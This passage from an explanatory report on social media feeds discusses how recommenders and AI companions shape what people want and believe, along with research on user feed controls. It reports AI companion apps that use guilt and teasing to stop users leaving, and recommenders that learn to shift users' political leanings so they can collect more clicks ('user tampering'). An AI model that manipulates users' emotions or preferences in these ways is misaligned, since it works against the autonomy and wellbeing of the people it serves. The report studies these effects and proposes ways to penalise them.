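| Users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The answers to the last question suggest that many users valued the platform mainly because other people were there. A company that asked only the first question would miss this and conclude that its users valued the platform highly. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which people have little reason to use just because their friends do. Only 5% of participants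 said they would prefer a world without map apps.

These figures probably don't apply to users in general. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others do. The answers were also inconsistent. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a month's break, perhaps before exams, without wanting the app gone permanently. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for a break, while 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

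The student in the example has good reasons for opening Instagram and would stand by her choice after thinking it over, but she can't control whether her classmates use it. A time limit or a better ranking formula might improve her evenings on the app, but neither would give her the option she wants most.

### Wanting a companion and liking it

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which shows when they want to stop. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after a few exchanges. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used one of six emotional tactics to prolong the chat. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret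 or offered a selfie.

The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults and found that they increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Message counts don't distinguish people who write back to complain from people who are enjoying the chat. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measured only the length of each chat could be driving customers away.

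Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a mild form of this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal calculations. The warm versions joked, described feelings and experiences of their own, and expressed interest in building a relationship.

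In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in all groups, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Yet people found them no more helpful, and a month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

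This fits the idea that wanting can outlast liking, but the evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often a little sad when something ends. The researchers also measured feelings and intentions, not whether anyone later sought out a companion. The clearest lesson for companies is that developers who test a chatbot in single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth after a month.

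What people choose can also depend on what they happen to have tried. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned partners at random. After five minutes of conversation, participants rated AI support above human support only if they had asked for an AI. But when they chose a partner for the future, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether participants had originally wanted an AI or a human.

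The sample sizes suggest that most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, rather than from chatbots drawing people away from one another. About 68% of those who talked to an AI had wanted one at the start, and that share hardly changed. Among those who talked to a person, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

A longer study in the same paper, carried out with OpenAI, does show a move towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. The change occurred among those who talked about personal matters or whatever they liked, with hardly any change among those given impersonal topics.

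Shi and colleagues relied on what people said they would do, and nobody knows whether participants later confided less in their friends. Such a shift also need not be a loss of agency. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Similarly, someone who goes back to a new café because the coffee was better than she expected has learned something about the coffee. But her return shows less about her earlier tastes than it seems to, because she might have become a regular at the café next door if she had tried that first.

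### What people say is also unreliable

If behaviour is a poor guide, companies could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking about twenty posts for each participant according to her stated preferences. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they dropped posts from the other political side, and they contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement-ranked ones. A larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that people would have been glad to see. Even so, ranking by stated preferences may show users less from people who disagree with them.

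People also find it hard to put their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. One copy of the AI received only a person's choices, and another received only the person's instructions. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the participants' choices from 13 new pairs, compared with 71% for the copy with the instructions and 65% for the AI with no information about the person. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

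The problem was mostly in the instructions people wrote. When an AI wrote them instead, based on a person's 13 choices, predictions were correct 73% of the time. People tended to write about the "highest" prize or the best "chance", while the AI wrote more about expected value.

This is good evidence that people's choices can reveal more about their preferences than their words do, but the test favoured choices because Ellis and Huang measured success by how well the AI predicted further choices of the same kind. The choices were also between lotteries, which don't tempt people to stay up late. Ellis and Huang note that stated and revealed preferences may diverge when people give too much weight to the present. Software that had learned from the clock enthusiast's behaviour at one in the morning might predict very well what she would watch at the same time the next night, but still not help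 her get to bed.

Letting each person decide which method to use would not reliably solve the problem. The AI was more accurate with choices for 46% of participants, more accurate with written instructions for 28%, and equally accurate with either for the rest. When participants were asked which copy of the AI should decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

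## Do recommender systems change what people want and believe?

Asking whether a feed gives people what they want assumes that their wants stay the same while they use it, but the clock enthusiast's wants changed. Her video app changed what she saw by putting clock clips between the recipes, and it changed what she watched because she could only pick from what was there. It may also have changed what she wanted, so that she would now look for clocks in a library or on another app. Only that last change is a preference shift. A feed changes a belief when it alters an opinion in the same lasting way.

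An audit of a user's feed can show what it offered her, and her viewing history shows what she watched, but neither shows whether her tastes changed. To find that out, researchers have to either question her outside the feed or take the feed away, and compare her with similar people who had a different feed.

### Why a predictable user is worth more

Suppose the clock enthusiast wants clocks on half her evenings and recipes on the other half. Each evening the feed fills her screen with one of the two, with no data on which she wants that night, so it will show the right one on about 50 evenings out of 100. If she came to want clocks on 90% of her evenings, the feed could show the right one on 90 out of 100 by always showing clocks, though she might be no happier.

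Suppose a certain run of clips would change her this way over 20 evenings, although she would watch none of them. The feed would then guess right on about 72 of the remaining 80 evenings, which is still more than the 50 it would get without changing her. A system that maximises the total over 100 evenings would therefore score higher by changing her, but one that counts only tonight's response would never start, because she wouldn't watch the first evening's clips.

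Engineers can build the second sort of system with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives other reasons why some tastes bring more reward than others. A platform may have more material for one taste, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one.

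### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions or interests to raise its long-run reward. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because he noticed his friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Explaining their clicks therefore requires including interests that the system never observes. Its recommendations may change those interests and so affect its later reward, as in the earlier diagram of the clock clips.

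Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if a system could raise its expected reward by altering people's interests. They say a system "exploits" tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a site that recommends 30 articles to each reader, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Whenever partisans saw an article from the other side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The program wasn't given this rule and had to learn it.

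The program learned to use the rule. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it collected clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The rule did not affect centrists, and the program gave them what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of partisan that were not included in training.

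Yet tampering gained the program little over a crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the program kept settling on tampering when a safer strategy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering and lose little, at least in a world like the simulated one.

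The simulation depends heavily on its rule about partisans. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised, but the evidence is mixed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised. The simulation is good evidence that a learning program can find and use such a weakness, but it cannot show that people have it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simple algorithm that is certain to find the best strategy eventually, whereas the more complex ones companies use might miss it.

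One possible remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of the user's original interests, so that changing those interests doesn't increase its reward. But such a model goes out of date. If a user took up politics for her own reasons, her feed would still be based on her old interests.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model to infer each user's preferences and predict their next choice, using records of what users saw and chose. They then use the model to simulate how users would respond to the new recommender, and track how the inferred preferences change.

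It is harder to decide which movements are bad. Carroll and colleagues choose two reference points that they consider fairly safe. One is the set of preferences a user started with. The other is the set she would have developed with a feed that picked items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". A recommender trained with their penalty earns credit for an item under all three sets of preferences:

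score = value by present tastes + value by original tastes + value by tastes under a random feed

If a feed made someone want only clocks, a clip about clocks would score well by her present tastes but probably poorly by the other two standards.

They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy:

| Recommender | Value by present tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed | Total |
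|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run system got the most engagement by supplying things that users would not have valued at the start. The penalty largely solved this problem but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

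In the version of the test that produced these results, the researchers knew exactly how users' tastes changed. When they had to rely on the forecasting model instead, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the unpenalised one. An unpenalised system trained on the model's simulated choices had an estimated total of 7.17 and a true total of 3.36. A company could therefore choose the better system and still underestimate how much harm the other would do.

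Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulated users to be more predictable when they held certain tastes, so the long-run system could gain by shifting users towards those tastes. A random feed is also an odd standard for which changes in taste are natural. It would rarely have shown the clock enthusiast a clock, so the method would penalise her feed for giving her a hobby she is glad to have. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, and they do not settle whether to judge a change by her earlier or later preferences.

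Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed recommender tampers with its users in this way. The incentive exists, since YouTube and Meta have both worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured". Later experiments on people can show that a feed changed someone's opinion, but not that the system chose its recommendations because they would change it. To test for tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, researchers would need to know what the same system would have learned if users' interests never responded to it, and outsiders have no way to find out.

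### Ratings that influence ratings

Some of the earliest experiments on people studied the predicted ratings that shopping and film sites display. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes. When the system showed participants false ratings, their own ratings moved towards the false ones. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number seen beforehand draws a later judgment towards it.

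A follow-up, *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016), found that personalized predictions and other customers' average ratings had similar effects. Showing both had no greater effect than showing one. Presenting the recommendations as a list of top items seemed to reduce or remove the bias.

A viewer who gives a programme four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it more, or may only have used the scale differently. The researchers surveyed viewers immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether anyone wanted more programmes of that kind a month later. Even a change in how viewers use the scale can matter, because a recommender that learns from ratings will use the inflated ratings to infer viewers' tastes.

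### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. They measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party and its supporters, between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues, who audited Twitter's feed, report that the chronological feed had no significant effect. Companion experiments that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements did not detect effects on polarisation either.

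The experiment changed people's feeds a great deal, with no detectable change in their politics. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger points out that Meta's ranking showed people less political content, and far less content from untrustworthy sources, than the chronological feed did. People also spent much less time on the platforms with the chronological feed. Removing the algorithm is therefore unlikely to have a large, quick effect on people's politics, but these users had already spent years with it.

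### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. The slanted version offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and a fourth on the other side, while the balanced version offered two from each side. People watched for 23 minutes on average.

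Slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose. The share of liberal videos among those chosen was 6 percentage points higher for liberals with slanted recommendations than for liberals with balanced ones, and 12 points lower for conservatives with slanted recommendations than for conservatives with balanced ones. But people picking at random would also have differed by about 12 points, because the videos on offer were different.

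Their opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slant had a significant effect in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so sizeable immediate effects are unlikely. Whether the first video, which the researchers assigned, was liberal or conservative sometimes affected moderates more than the later slant did.

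The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or did not. Which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions, although almost 90% said they had learned something. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. But they collected those recommendations without any personal viewing history, so a long-standing user might see something different.

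### Reranking posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted particular posts instead of replacing the whole ranking. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, the extension changed feeds on the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

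Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than their control group (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the results are somewhat more credible because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects.

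In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when the extension hid hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when it added them. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, as one would expect if the effect lasts only as long as the exposure. The change in warmth lasted at least until the following day, when participants took that survey, but nobody knows whether it lasted a month.

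When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed changes that the researchers had not made. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that the reranking was basically impossible to notice. People rarely know what a feed would otherwise have shown them, so they probably feel just as much in charge when someone has reordered it.

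Stray and colleagues tried a similar method for much longer. They tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also pushed down insults and outrage. The other three added news, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or political posts likely to interest both sides.

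Averaged across the five, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by a tiny amount, 0.027 standard deviations. This was one of only three statistically significant effects among the ten main outcomes. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and the added news did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news.

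Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. They may have disliked the new posts or missed the posts that were replaced. A ranking can therefore make people a little less hostile but give them a feed they like less, so they might not choose that ranking themselves.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

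In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking that X itself used in 2023. They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

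| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of opinions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

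The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also contained far fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, which added those accounts to their chronological feeds as well. If they had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

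This helps explain why switching off the algorithm may not undo its effects. It also means that a chronological feed may not reflect only the user's own choices. Someone who follows an activist chose to do so, perhaps for good reasons, but she might never have come across him without the algorithm.

However, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different groups of people. Those who switched it off had mostly been using the default feed, while those who switched it on had previously opted out of it. The second group may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control. It was also much smaller, so the main finding rests on about 1,200 people. Participants knew whether their feed was algorithmic, but not necessarily that the algorithm favoured one side.

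### Why the results differ

Longer studies have not always found larger effects, although short exposure is an obvious explanation for weak ones. Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube is long for a laboratory experiment but trivial beside years of daily use. Yet six months of Stray and colleagues' rankings changed feelings about the parties no more than a week of Piccardi and colleagues' rankings did. The comparison is rough, because the rankings differed and Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Still, it provides no evidence that small effects accumulate.

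The results also depend on what researchers measure. Party loyalties, which most adults have held for years, barely moved in any of the studies. Opinions about a recent event, such as a new criminal investigation, have had less time to settle. Tastes in entertainment may be easier still to change, but these large experiments concentrated on politics, so they provide little evidence about whether a feed can make someone love clocks, which is closer to what the simulations modeled.

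People also choose what to watch, and often choose what they already agree with. Liu and colleagues found that participants in every group of liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. A video is unlikely to change the mind of someone who already agrees with it. In the study of X's algorithm, the shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A small average effect can therefore hide a larger effect on receptive people, although Liu and colleagues looked for especially susceptible groups and found none.

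Results also depend on what the usual feed is compared with. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, so the effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to one kind of post. Taking people off a platform is a bigger change. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, unlike people who were only switched to a chronological feed in 2020.

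These experiments do not measure the effect on the people who make the posts. Munger argues that creators watch their audience figures closely and adapt to them, and that social media probably has its largest effects this way. If a video app rewards clips that stop just before the clock ticks, clock repairers will start to film them that way. Viewers in both the treatment and control groups of an experiment will then find more of those clips on the app, so comparing the groups cannot reveal the change.

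Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to write hostile posts that the software rates as constructive. To find out which happens, a platform would have to change the ranking for an entire community of creators and their audiences, and track what they post and believe.

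## Do feed settings give users real control?

Researchers changed people's feeds in the experiments on X and Facebook, but users can also change their own through platform settings. If the clock enthusiast wants fewer clocks before her exams, she can mark a clip "Not Interested" or remove the topic in a menu. Such a setting may be a placebo that makes her feel in charge without changing her feed, or it may change her feed but seem broken to her.

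*PILOT* (2025), a paper about tools for designing one's own feed, notes that people often struggle to see how their signals affect later recommendations. Some develop theories about the algorithm and change their behaviour to influence it.

### Sliders that do nothing

For *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues interviewed some people and tested others online, using a feed they had built. A slider was supposed to set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be, but the placebo version showed random posts. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

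The researchers also asked how people managed their own social media. Using the platforms' existing settings made little difference to how satisfied people were, and many improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro later worked on a larger experiment that found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some a slider that shuffled the posts, and some a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no setting and saw the posts in chronological or random order. Hsu and colleagues estimate that providing a setting raised satisfaction by 0.13 points, and almost certainly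 by less than 0.45.

The researchers also used the different versions to test possible sources of a placebo effect. Satisfaction rose slightly among people who used a slider, whether or not it worked, apparently because they felt more in control. This fits the idea that they expected the slider to improve the feed and then judged the feed more kindly. The researchers found little evidence for three other explanations. If people simply enjoyed clicking, the swap button should have pleased them. If they liked having a control available, they should have been happier with a slider they never touched. If random posts were more interesting than recent ones, the random feed should have done well without a slider.

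Even this effect was small. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and only 28% of the people who had the slider used it.

The 2018 slider may also have had a real use, even though it was a placebo. Participants saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider showed them new posts even when their setting didn't determine which ones. In the later experiment, participants could see more posts by scrolling. Hsu and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation, but they ruled out some others. The effect stayed small when they recruited regular Twitter users, had the same people try several versions, and removed the description of what the slider did.

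Using a slider that responds at once for a minute is still very different from using a "see less" button for months when it may take days to have any visible effect. People might believe that such a button works for longer, or stop believing it sooner.

Outside the laboratory, companies have also misled people about settings. Hsu and colleagues describe Facebook settings that appeared to restrict a user's data to "Friends Only", although Facebook still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. The company later paid $5 billion in a settlement. They also imagine a kinder deception, in which a platform quietly ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. She might approve if she knew, but she would still have less control over her feed than she thought.

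### Choosing a filter and liking the posts less

A setting can also make people more satisfied with a platform but more critical of its content. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), people judged posts from a fictional platform. Half could choose to filter out toxic political posts, but everyone judged the same posts. Those offered the choice were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who weren't offered it.

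Alqabandi and colleagues think that the filter raised people's expectations, so they examined the posts more critically, or that people were trying to "train" the algorithm with their ratings. People who expected a clean feed may really have had a worse time reading it, but those who marked posts as hostile to teach the system what to remove may have been no more upset than anyone else.

In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive content gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw both positive and negative content. So even a filter that works may make its users more sensitive to whatever it lets through. The comparison in the first experiment is weaker evidence, because people who want a filter probably dislike hostile posts more to begin with, and the result depends on how closely the people they were compared with resembled them.

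People can also feel more in control when their recommendations stay the same. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), 20 young adults used their own TikTok accounts in a laboratory. When they had to tap each video to start it, their average score on a questionnaire about agency rose from 4.56 to 5.25. When they had to press "load more" after a fixed number of videos, it rose only to 4.75, which was not statistically significant.

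Tapping to play gives people real control over whether a video starts, but no more control over which video comes next. A questionnaire about feeling in control may not distinguish between the two. Participants also preferred the "load more" button, which helped less than tapping to play. One participant reported opening TikTok "to let myself be carried along". People can have good reasons for choosing that experience, and having to tap before every clip would spoil it.

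### What happens after "Not Interested"

To test whether a setting changes the feed, researchers need two accounts with the same history, only one of which uses the setting. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created such accounts for *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok's main feed. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data it sent to TikTok's servers about each video an account had watched or skipped. They then cloned the account by sending the same data from a new one. In a test, the feeds of four clones contained about as many cooking videos as the original account's feed, and far more than the feeds of new accounts with no history.

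The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic and three phases of 200 videos per run. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok adapted quickly. In the runs Kaplan and colleagues describe, cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of the feed and fitness 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other topics 1.5% each.

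In the second phase, clones of these accounts tried to get rid of the topic. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues had first tried this with cooking alone, using two accounts for each method:

| What the accounts did | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
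| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut cooking videos by 84%, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The accounts that used the button had watched cooking videos first, so on this evidence an explicit signal can outweigh an implicit one. Skipping, which resembles the fast scrolling that people described to Vaccaro and colleagues, cut cooking videos by almost half.

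Across the fifteen full runs, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. In the third phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the returning account then received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
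|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button has an effect, but many TikTok users have complained that it doesn't. Kaplan and colleagues point out that both can be true. A feed that is 4.75% cooking still shows a cooking video about once in every 21, and someone trying to avoid diet videos may find that far too often. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. And few people would reject every video on a topic 200 videos in a row, as software can.

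However, the software never simulated a new interest. A real person who rejected cooking would probably watch something else, which might reduce the number of cooking videos in their feed faster. The audit also tested TikTok's algorithm at only one point in time, and it relied on an older ChatGPT model that missed about a fifth of cooking videos when the researchers checked it.

In an older audit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more critical of the controls on a different platform, YouTube. *Compass* (2026), another paper on feed design, cites the audit as *Investigating YouTube's Ineffective User Controls*.

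### Should a rejected topic stay away?

The relapses may not show a failure of control, because the accounts that relapsed had gone back to watching every video on the topic. If the clock enthusiast gives up clock videos in May and starts watching them again after her exams, she would probably want her feed to show them again. Holding her to what she said in May would override her more recent choice.

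But she may have pressed the button to protect herself from late-night lapses, in which case she would want it to keep working during them. Her viewing history could look the same in both cases, so the app would have to ask her which she meant.

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, proposes distinguishing between asking for less of a topic, pausing it for a month, and excluding it until further notice. A request for less could weaken as the user's behaviour changes, but a month's pause should last a month even if she reads an article on the topic. The student could then choose a pause until her last exam.

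The audit did not test whether a topic returns by itself or after a single lapse, because every account that stopped pressing TikTok's button also began watching the topic again. In ten of the fifteen runs, an account that had used the button and then watched the topic again did not get significantly more of it than its twin. That is good for someone who wants the button's effect to last, but less good for someone who has changed her mind. Some of those ten runs may still have included smaller increases, since each comparison involved only two accounts and a strict statistical test.

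### Settings that nobody opens

Even settings that work don't help people who never use them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports that only 26% of people have ever used settings that reduce sensitive content. Among those who knew about the settings and hadn't used them, 26% said they didn't have enough time, 14% said the settings were too complex and 10% said they couldn't find them.

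Most people, then, keep the company's default. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) summarises two trials on an imitation platform, and *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them more fully. In that trial, 3,500 British adults signed up to the platform and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". When neither option was preselected, 24% chose the reduced version, compared with only 15% when "All content types" was preselected. Adding examples of sensitive content to the page with nothing preselected raised the share from 24% to 29%.

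Participants then went through 24 posts. Those who had kept all content saw 12 posts containing hate, violence or misinformation, and those who had chosen the reduced version saw two. At the end, the platform asked whether they wanted to keep their setting, and 88% did. Shakhina and colleagues had expected people who signed up with an option already selected to switch more often, because some of them would have accepted it without thinking, but they found no significant difference.

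This could mean that the default did little harm. People saw the unfiltered feed, had an easy chance to leave it, and stayed. But the preselected option had apparently led about nine in every hundred people to accept a feed they would otherwise have turned down, and they didn't leave it after seeing it. Many people probably didn't care much either way. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trials with Ofcom, takes a similar view in *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds* and suggests that people may prefer to skip a post or block an account when they need to.

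If so, a user's setting is weak evidence of what she values, and a company can't cite it as proof that she wanted violent posts. The default didn't override any strong wish of hers, either. The default matters more for people who do care but missed the choice when they signed up, and examples on the page might help them. Participants in the trial had little at stake, though, since they would use the feed for no more than a few minutes.

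The other trial tested whether prompts would get existing users to check their settings. Only 4% did so without a prompt, compared with 17% to 23% of those who received one. Prompts that stressed how easy it was to change a setting worked better (23%) than prompts that offered a sense of control (17%). Ofcom trusts such comparisons more than the exact percentages, because people may behave differently on a real platform.

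### Telling the feed what to show

Meta added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to Facebook posts in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to its *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The technology site 9to5Mac reported at the time that "Show more" raised a post's ranking score only temporarily. Facebook users can also hide posts that contain particular words, or press an X to remove a post. Meta's *User Control* says that pressing the X trains its systems to deliver fewer similar posts. The newest settings let people describe in writing what they want to see.

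On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting people describe their interests to a chatbot, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. They can also add or remove topics in a list of interests the system has inferred. After they press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. The company says recommendations in the main feed and in Reels, its short videos, then change immediately.

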